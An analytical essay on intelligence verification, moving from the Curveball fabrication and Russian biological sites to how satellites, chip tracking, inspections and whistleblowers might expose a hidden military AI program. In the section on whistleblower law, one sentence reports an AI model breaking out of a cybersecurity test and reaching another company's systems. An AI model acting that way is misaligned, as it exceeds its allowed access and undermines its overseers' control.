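The CIA had been warned about Curveball more than once. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the agency that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the German service told him over lunch that Curveball might be making it all up. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on the laboratories. The estimate cited three other sources, with one report each. One of them later took back his story, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared another a fabricator but had forgotten to withdraw his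 report.

### Which checks were missing?

Analysts checked some of what Curveball said. His descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, and American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked. Other intelligence confirmed that some of the places he mentioned existed. But a chemical engineer can describe a workable machine without having seen one. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer objected that the evidence about the places showed only that Curveball had been to them, and that he could have found some of his information in public sources. The analyst who believed Curveball seems to have won the argument.

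Pasechnik's account went through checks that Curveball's did not. The British confirmed who Pasechnik was and questioned him in person for months, and Americans took part. The Defense Intelligence Agency regarded itself as a "conduit" for Curveball's reports and did not try to find out whether he had held the job he claimed. It left that to the analysts, who could judge his story but knew very little about him.

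The Germans also refused to let the Americans question Curveball. One American official met him briefly in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the result was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The CIA did not get to question him properly until March 2004.

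The Americans could compare Curveball's story with satellite images, but they ignored the result. He said that trailers drove in and out of a particular site, and images showed a wall across their route. Two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellite surveillance. When CIA interviewers finally asked Curveball about the wall, he had no explanation. An image that is nearly useless for finding a hidden program can still be excellent for testing a witness, because he has given specific details that analysts can check against it.

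Analysts also explained away the failure to find the laboratories. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the laboratories. But under Bayes's rule, if finding them would have raised the probability that the program existed, failing to find them had to lower it, at least slightly.

The commission blamed the agencies' assumptions about Iraq more than their handling of Curveball. Those assumptions grew out of an earlier error, when American intelligence seriously underestimated Iraq's biological program before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq admitted the program's true extent only in 1995, after inspectors had confronted it with evidence of imports too large for any civilian use and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, had defected. Analysts learned from Kamil that Iraq hid its weapons well, which made it easier for them to believe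 Curveball's false account.

Before they met Pasechnik, his questioners had also believed that a program existed. Their main protection against a liar was that they could question him directly and check his biography.

### Misleading images

The October 2002 estimate also relied on satellite images that misled analysts without anyone lying. Analysts concluded that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production, mainly because the images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, but they might equally have carried water or firefighting equipment.

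The trucks seemed to become busier from March 2002, when the United States also began taking many more pictures of suspect sites. The commission thought the additional pictures might explain at least part of the apparent increase. Some analysts did not know that the pattern of photography had changed. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, using interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

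Curveball's testimony about biological weapons made the mistake about the trucks more likely. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had come from confidence about biological ones. Analysts had partly relied on the testimony to interpret the images, so the two supported each other less than they seemed to.

A state can deceive a rival that relies on either insiders or technical means. It can put weapons work inside ordinary factories, as the Soviet Union did, or send false information through a double agent, as the United States did before the Biopreparat decision. Doing both at once is harder, because the false witness's story has to match what satellites and inspectors can see. Comparing the two sources stops helping if analysts explain away every mismatch as another deception.

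### What can a government show the public?

Governments can publish an image more easily than they can produce a witness. Britain kept Pasechnik's name secret for more than three years. Germany let the United States use Curveball's information in public but expected it to protect him as a source, so nobody in Powell's audience could question him or investigate his past. Even if a good witness convinces the officials who interview him, everyone else has to trust their description of him.

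Outside experts can at least examine a satellite image and argue about what it shows. They can also buy their own, since private companies now sell images detailed enough to follow the construction of a single building. But the public still needs someone to explain what the building is for, and that explanation may rest on secret evidence or a guess.

### New buildings at Sergiev Posad-6

Sergiev Posad-6 is a closed military site northeast of Moscow where the Soviet Union researched biological weapons. Alibek said the army kept smallpox in the town, which was then called Zagorsk. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, notes that the site and two others under the Ministry of Defense remained off-limits to inspectors.

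On 25 October 2024 the Washington Post reported on satellite images of the site from the companies Planet Labs and Maxar. According to the Lowy Institute, the newspaper counted ten new buildings totaling more than 250,000 square feet, several with features of laboratories for extremely dangerous microbes. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the images as consistent with a high-containment laboratory, which is designed to keep such microbes from escaping.

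The images are good evidence that Russia is building on a large scale, and fairly good evidence that it is building laboratories. They are poor evidence of what the laboratories are for, because vaccine research on dangerous diseases needs the same precautions as weapons research. The site's commander, Sergey Borisevich, called it the "backbone" of Russia's biological defense system, and the photographs cannot disprove that. The site's history and the refusal to admit inspectors are better reasons for suspicion.

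Accounts differ on when the expansion at Sergiev Posad began. Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* puts the start shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Lowy Institute connects it with the failed attempt to take Kyiv. The Romanian report *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete*, from Libertatea, dates it to late 2021. That date would rule out the failure at Kyiv as the reason and would fit a response to the Covid-19 pandemic, since the center had officially helped to develop Russian vaccines. Dated images should be able to settle this, although the sources may just disagree about what counts as the start.

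The US government alleges more than the images show. In its 2023 compliance report, the State Department repeated its allegation that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies. The Geopost quotes a US report that named the institute at Sergiev Posad as an example of Russia modernizing old facilities that "could support its present-day offensive program." That wording treats the program's existence as established and the buildings as capacity that could support it.

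The U.S. Department of State issued another edition of *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) in April 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), it warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran "raises concerns" about whether they are complying with the BWC. This is milder than the 2023 allegation, but a newspaper's one-line summary of three countries is too little to show that Washington has changed its assessment.

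American officials may have an informant or intercepted messages that justify their certainty, but the public cannot know, and past cases offer no simple rule for when to trust them. Officials kept most of their evidence secret both when they were right about the cause of the Sverdlovsk epidemic and when they were wrong about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

### The laboratory on Lisy Island

In September 2026, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked a second Russian site, a closed laboratory on Lisy Island, to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. The island is in a reservoir northwest of Moscow, and the laboratory belongs to a civilian body, the Federal Medical-Biological Agency. Satellite images from July 2026 show a large laboratory building, housing and a helicopter pad, but they reveal little about the laboratory's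 work.

According to Libertatea, the head of the laboratory, Vladimir Maksimov, previously worked for years at the military institute in Sergiev Posad, which the United States sanctioned in 2020. Leitenberg thinks the timing of the expansion and the appointment of former military staff suggest that military work may be growing under civilian cover. Biopreparat used the same arrangement. *Rusi obnovujú výskumné zariadenie biologických zbraní na ostrove Lisij*, a report from the Slovak news agency TASR, adds details of building contracts and a May 2026 advertisement for a laboratory assistant to work with microbes from all four Russian danger groups.

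Careers, contracts and job advertisements are better clues to a facility's purpose than the shape of its roof, and journalists can collect them without waiting for a defector. These clues can still have an innocent explanation, because a civilian laboratory that studies dangerous viruses would also want to hire people who have worked on them for the military.

Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed in August 2026 that the laboratory was experimenting with dangerous microbes for the Russian armed forces. According to TASR, it published no documents, images or other evidence. Ukraine has a motive to make the accusation because it is at war with Russia, but it may also have sources it cannot reveal. American intelligence documents from 1957 and 1961 named the island as a possible biological weapons site, but they don't show what a laboratory completed in 2025 is doing now.

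## What could technical means reveal of a concealed military AI program?

Technical means could probably find a very large AI data center, but they would often miss a small one. From outside, they could show almost nothing about whether a data center's models were for military or civilian use. A concealed military AI program is military AI development that a state hides from its rivals or inside civilian work, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. The main things to look for are the chips and buildings that supply compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

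### Is there a treaty to enforce?

No treaty in force appears to limit military AI in a way that outsiders can check. The United States launched a political declaration on the subject in 2023, but it is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

Researchers have drafted much stricter rules for AI in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations in a run. The draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit of compute), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The draft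 is about AI far more capable than humans, so a small military system could be legal under it. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A government looking for a rival's hidden military AI is therefore gathering intelligence, not enforcing a treaty. The Soviet Union had signed the BWC and had to keep denying that it was in breach, whereas a state with a secret AI program can say nothing and refuse inspections. Most research on verification assumes an agreement and substantial cooperation, so its more hopeful findings apply only partly here.

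### What would there be to find?

A state might hide any of these:

- A large training run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a new model. This could happen in a data center that everyone knows about.
- A secret data center, which could train new models or run existing ones.
- The military adaptation of a civilian model, for example by training it further on military data. This usually takes much less compute than making the model did.
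- Research on algorithms, the methods that let developers get more out of the same chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. The Soviet program, by comparison, needed a test island, hardened production buildings and closed towns.

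### Power, heat and satellite images

The largest training runs are the easiest to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if current trends hold, the largest run in two years could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

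Epoch AI, a research group, already monitors the biggest AI data centers from outside. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work, then estimate each site's power and compute from images, building permits and company disclosures. They judged from an image taken on 26 September 2025 that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

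These successes mostly concern sites that nobody was trying to hide. A secret data center would have no press release and perhaps no public permit. According to Epoch AI in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, even the United States has many data centers below 100 MW that could add up to significant AI compute.

Heat is another possible signal. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared images particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask, though they also list ways to mask it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images could distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. An infrared image could help by showing that a building gives off steady heat day and night, but a data center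 that stores bank records also gives off steady heat.

Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators would also have to rule out large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, which draw power around the clock. According to the survey, mid-size sites have no power signature that would let outsiders identify them.

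Investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation to measure the power, or spies who could steal its data. A determined state could generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and that the US Navy has at least a hundred of them.

Power data is more useful for checking a site that analysts already suspect. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse may draw far more electricity than a warehouse needs. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly describes instruments that detect a site's physical emissions as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

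### Why the signal is shrinking

Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Over two years, the first trend reduces the power needed by a factor of 2.6 and the second by a factor of 9, or about 23 together. If both trends held, a model that took a 130 MW cluster to train would need a cluster of only about 6 MW two years later.

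This rough calculation assumes a state that is content with the abilities of two-year-old models. A state that wants to match the best civilian models has to keep building larger sites, because its rivals do. The most ambitious secret program would therefore be the most visible, but many military uses may not need the newest models.

A state could also divide one large training run among several sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as one with 100,000, but none of the twenty stands out. Google has already trained its Gemini models across multiple data centers, though it wasn't trying to hide them. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for other developers. They argue that a government willing to break an agreement would accept costs that were, say, 30 percent higher.

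Even one such site, drawing as much power as a small town, could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in just under six days. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40 percent of its rated speed. Then 5,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the limit in 500,000 seconds.

Sites that train a model together have to exchange data, and signals intelligence can look for that traffic. *How to Catch a GPU* lists network traffic with patterns characteristic of large training runs as one possible sign. But developers are finding ways for sites to exchange data less often, and a single site with no outside connection would produce no such traffic.

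### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centers, and over 80 percent of the power they used in 2024 was for work other than AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for imports beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases. They acknowledge that a state could evade these checks with shell companies, older chips or chips it makes itself.

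American prosecutions provide examples of this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people have repeatedly tried to get around the rules. None of the cases below shows that the chips went to a military program, and most rest on charges that a court has yet to test.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes an alleged scheme that began in 2023 and used a front company called Janford Realtor. The group allegedly falsified shipping papers and contracts, and the sellers received wire transfers from China. On 8 December the Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that on the same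 day President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. Once a sale is legal, the buyer no longer needs to hide it, and investigators have one less reason to trace the chips.

The largest case became public in March 2026. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others connected with the company. The three men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million went on to China. Super Micro was not charged and said it was cooperating.

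The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors as well. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that they set out dummy servers with Super Micro's labels and boxes for inspections while the real machines were on their way to China. The indictment mentions an audit in August 2025. Biopreparat's managers also prepared rooms for visitors. However, each chip can carry a unique identifier, which gives chip inspectors a check that biologists in a clean laboratory lack, but only if they look at more than labels and boxes.

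Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for one H100, at which $510 million would buy 17,000 chips. The true number was probably lower, because servers contain other parts and newer chips cost more, but it could still be enough for two or three of the 5,000-chip sites that are hard to find by their power use.

Later reports describe similar routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists respectable-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia, relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (November 2026) covers a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Leasing is harder to trace because a customer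 in another country can use a chip without importing it.

The evidence in these cases is mostly commercial: payments, contracts, shipping papers and the people who handled them. American investigators could obtain it because much of the trade passed through companies and people within their reach. They would not have this access if a state bought chips from its own factories. Investigators discovered all of these cases, so we cannot tell from them how many others went unnoticed.

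Oversized imports helped expose Iraq's biological program, but it would be hard to infer a military AI program from large purchases of AI chips. Civilian companies buy these chips by the hundreds of thousands, so a military order could go unnoticed.

### Monitoring inside the data center

Several proposals would put monitoring in or next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many such methods, along with older ones. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings.

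| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Rating and time to set up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible or infrared | Nobody's | High, under 1 year | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Financial intelligence | Banks outside the rival state | High, under 1 year | Shell companies |
| Register of chips and their owners | The rival state | High, under 1 year | Omits chips that nobody declares |
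| Sensors on chips in data centers | The rival state | High, 1 to 3 years | Covers only known sites |
| Locating chips by the delay in their replies to servers | Chip makers and chip owners | High, 2 to 4 years | A stolen digital key would let another chip fake the location |
| Tamper-proof chips | Chip makers | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Unproven against a capable state |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | Chip makers, or owners who give access | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Hard to design so that both sides trust it |

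A high rating means that governments could easily start using a method, not that the method is likely to find a hidden program. Satellite images have a high rating, but Scher and Thiergart do not expect a verification system to rely much on searching for secret data centers. Only the first two methods in the table work today without the rival's consent.

Baker and colleagues examine which combinations of methods could verify an agreement from start to finish, and they identify six independent layers. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to these six layers because a state could evade them even if the verifier used them well.

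They expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial research and development is done. Chip makers have a mixed record on security. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of a certified Intel security component. If today's AI chips proved just as weak, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Their framework also implies that the system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to hide something will choose the part that is easiest to defeat. Perfect monitoring of declared data centers would be little use if the state had an undeclared one. Their main technical answers to undeclared sites are to track chips from the factory onward or to build chips that block forbidden work. Both require chip makers to take part, and older chips would need separate treatment.

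Newer proposals are designed to make monitoring more acceptable to the owner. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network devices that record what the chips did. The owner keeps the record, and the verifier receives only a signed code calculated from it. Later the verifier can ask for a random part of the record, and if the owner has changed it, the code won't match. This protects business secrets, but the owner still has to let someone install the devices.

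The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only totals, such as the compute that went into a model, would not be enough against covert development. It also says strong verification is most needed if the rules do not exempt military AI. Governments might well demand such an exemption, and monitoring would then miss the systems their rivals most want to know about.

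### Adapted models and small experiments

Adapting a civilian model may leave no physical trace of its own. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on a laptop, and a state that downloads a model doesn't have to ask its developer for anything. If a known data center did the extra training, its power use would look much the same as usual.

Procurement notices could help here, since an army may have to advertise when it buys software or hires specialists. Journalists found clues about the laboratory on Lisy Island in contracts and a job advertisement. But a state that wanted secrecy could buy through a civilian company or publish nothing, so a lack of notices would be very weak evidence that no adaptation was going on.

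Research on algorithms can require even fewer chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable." Eight is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The smallest of the smuggling cases allegedly involved at least 50 H200s, more than enough for this kind of work.

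Many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail on thousands, so researchers eventually need a larger test, which is easier to detect. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code in monitored data centers for unpublished methods. This could catch a secret laboratory when it tried to use its discovery at full scale, unless it also had a large secret data center. Inspectors could also test a rival's models for unexplained jumps in ability, but only if they had access to them.

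AI may soon do much of this research. At present a secret project needs both chips and skilled people, and Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. If AI systems took over their work, a hidden data center would be enough. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways to find covert projects.

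### How close is the parallel with Biopreparat?

A large data center is much easier to see than a biological laboratory. Epoch AI can estimate a site's compute from its power supply and likely chips, but Cold War analysts could make no comparable estimate for a plant like Stepnogorsk. A reliable estimate of the chips at a site gives a rough upper limit on the models it could train in a given time.

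Determining a facility's purpose is as hard in AI as in biology, and may be harder. A hall of servers has no equivalent of the weapon-filling space that inspectors saw at Pokrov and Berdsk. The same chips could train a translation model one week and a system for choosing military targets the next.

As at Stepnogorsk, ownership is a poor guide to who is using a facility. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it." AI companies rent compute from other companies, sometimes under secret arrangements, so analysts who trace a data center's owner may find only a company that rents to many customers.

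The Soviet Union built part of its biotechnology industry as cover, but a state with a large commercial AI industry already has cover. It could put its military work on an army base, where the location would be a better clue to the work's purpose than any feature of the building, but it would have little reason to if a commercial data center had room.

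## Would an insider expose a concealed military AI program?

An insider could explain what a data center's models are for, which outsiders cannot tell from its roof or its power supply. But a secret military AI project could be small and quick, and would then probably finish before any insider revealed it.

Researchers differ somewhat on how much to expect from insiders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work because both have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues say these methods are cheap and could start at short notice, but find their reliability unclear because a determined state could pick a few loyal people for the program and watch them closely.

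### Who would know?

Many people work on each large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could notice something wrong, such as the workers who build and maintain data centers.

A secret data center would need those workers too, along with guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and staff to handle money and contracts. Efforts to hide it could add witnesses. For example, a state might put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but it would probably need help from one of the few companies with experience building them, and some of that company's employees would then know about it.

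Most of these people would know that the data center existed but not that it did military work. Even an engineer who improved a model's ability to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs could reasonably believe that the customer was a traffic authority. Biopreparat's scientists at the lowest level of access also thought they had ordinary research jobs. Far fewer people might therefore understand a military project than work on it, and adapting a finished civilian model would take fewer people still.

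### Reporting channels, rewards and asylum

Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, with strong incentives to use them. His model is the whistleblower reward program of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The company settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

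A foreign government would not pay a fine for its secret AI project, so a rival or an international body would have to fund the rewards. Rewards also attract liars, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. This precaution is harder to apply to asylum, which the CIA suspected Curveball wanted, because an honest informant may be in danger long before anyone can check the story.

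Scher would extend asylum guarantees to the whistleblower's family. Alibek did not defect until he could bring his family with him. A state can remove much of the incentive to defect by keeping relatives at home whenever its scientists travel.

Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers, like satellites, among the methods one country can use without the rival state's agreement. The insider still has to get a message out. Tor and similar tools protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they are little help to someone who works under a camera or whose employer has tampered with their computer.

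For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors in person. The rival state would regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspectors, perhaps near the employees' offices. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that anyone with something to report would not stand out. The state could send impostors or keep its best-informed people away. Inspectors could partly guard against this by looking up the visitors' publications and testing whether they knew what their jobs required.

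### What could inspectors ask the staff?

Inspectors can also learn from employees who do not mean to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Employees can agree on a lie beforehand but may struggle to keep to it under questioning. Staff at Koltsovo, for example, contradicted one another about smallpox.

Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. This oversight would probably also discourage honesty, since few people would expose a state secret in front of an official from their own government. Polygraphs are unlikely to solve the problem. The CIA requires them for all its personnel, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie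 detectors, because governments could abuse them.

A more original proposal would let employees check what their employer has told the inspectors. The company would load part of its declaration, such as its training code and a record of how it divided its chips among projects, onto a laptop. An employee would read the parts that concerned her own work, with a representative of each side present but unable to see the screen. The inspectors would take away only a hash, a short code calculated from the files, to check that the company had shown her the same information it declared elsewhere.

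With this arrangement, an engineer could expose a violation she had not known about. Suppose her team used 3,000 chips all spring and the declaration lists only 1,000. She would notice the difference even if nobody had told her what the other 2,000 were for.

The method is better at checking quantities than purposes. If the company declares its chips and code accurately but describes a targeting model as traffic software, an engineer who believes that description will confirm it. The method also requires far more cooperation from the rival state than an asylum offer does. The state has to declare its computing, admit foreign inspectors and let its engineers talk to them, and it is unlikely to do so for a project whose existence it denies.

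Scher also considers asking five or more employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

### Espionage

Intelligence services can recruit employees, intercept messages and break into computers without the rival's consent. They can also search financial records for signs of unusual hiring or chip rentals. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on those with stronger ones. If the United States and China had an agreement, for instance, a smaller country might trust each of them to catch the other cheating. But it would have to accept much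 of what they said without proof, as the audience for Colin Powell's claims about Iraq did.

Scher even suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project and catch the researchers or chip owners who agree to help. Researchers who had heard of these stings might turn down a real recruiter for fear that he was an undercover investigator. But stings could work only where the police were trying to stop the project, and a government would hardly run them against its own military program.

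### Do AI workers speak out?

Some AI workers have criticized their employers at considerable risk to themselves. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Employees of AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026.

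AI specialists also have more ways to reveal a secret program than Soviet biologists did, since many change employers often and have colleagues in other countries. Some specialties are so small that investigators could approach most of the leading people individually. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps a handful of very good groups studying how to break hardware security, and that they know one another. A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring built into AI chips would probably need people with these skills.

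All this is fairly weak evidence about a secret military project. The people who signed the letters worked for companies in open societies and disclosed no state secrets, yet even they complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." Kokotajlo risked a fortune, but an engineer in a closed military laboratory might go to prison without any newspaper taking up the case. A government can also choose its staff for loyalty, so the kind of person who signs a public letter may never work on the project.

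Insiders may also see nothing to report, because without a treaty against it, many engineers would regard secret work for their own army as legitimate. A ban could change their minds. Scher guesses that if governments outlawed certain AI research, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Some of those who continued under orders might then want to leave.

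An insider would first have to know about the ban, and many Biopreparat scientists had apparently never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher therefore wants researchers to be taught the rules and how to report a violation, and national leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense even under orders. A government running a covert project might make the same declaration without meaning it.

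### What does the law protect?

As of early November 2026, the United States still had no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while protections for private employees mostly apply only to specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. They cite the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee from retaliation for warning the government beforehand.

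In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to fill this gap. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would prohibit "employment discrimination" against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). That protection matters because many of the risks that worry AI workers are not illegal. The bill would give whistleblowers six years to file a claim but would pay no rewards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

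The bill has moved slowly. Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November. The defense bill was not settled either; *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress that month to add stricter controls on chip exports.

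California's SB 53 already protects some AI workers, but Sayidali and colleagues note that its protection for safety warnings is limited to catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A secret military model could matter a great deal to a rival without posing such a risk. The law's definition of such risks also excludes lawful federal government activity, which probably leaves out most authorized military work.

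Congress might also override parts of California's law. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft House bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would protect whistleblowers but block state regulation of AI development for three years.

The European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. However, the act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive does not change the rules on classified information.

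None of these laws gives anyone a right to tell a foreign government about classified work. The American bill protects employees from losing their jobs after making a report, mainly to American authorities. An engineer who described a secret Pentagon project to Chinese inspectors could still face prosecution. A treaty that relied on insiders would therefore need each country to make certain disclosures legal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may tell inspectors, without allowing them to hand over copies of the models, data or code. Most governments would find even that hard to accept for military projects.

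### How likely is exposure in the first year?

If 200 people know what a project is for, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it in any given year, the same calculation that applies to Biopreparat's defectors gives a 33 percent chance that at least one of them will reveal it in the first year. A one-year project would therefore have about a two in three chance of finishing without any of them revealing it.

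The table shows how the chance of exposure changes with the number of informed people and the length of the project, assuming the 1 in 500 figure stays the same.

| People who know the purpose | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 200 | 33% | 70% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The result depends heavily on each informed person's yearly chance of talking, which is still a guess. If asylum and rewards raised that chance to 1 in 100, the chance that at least one of 200 people would talk in the first year would be 87 percent. If close surveillance cut it to 1 in 5,000, the first-year chance would be 4 percent. As with Biopreparat, the 200 people's decisions would not really be independent.

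A tip may also come too late to stop the work. If somebody exposed a one-year project, the tip would come about halfway through on average. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States waited more than six months before protesting in Moscow, and after a similar delay the project would be over. A government could still use the information, since the army would presumably keep the finished model for years. More people would also learn about the model as it came into use.

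### What would automation change?

AI systems are taking over some of the work that now makes people potential witnesses. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the figures do not show that the number of witnesses has fallen by a quarter.

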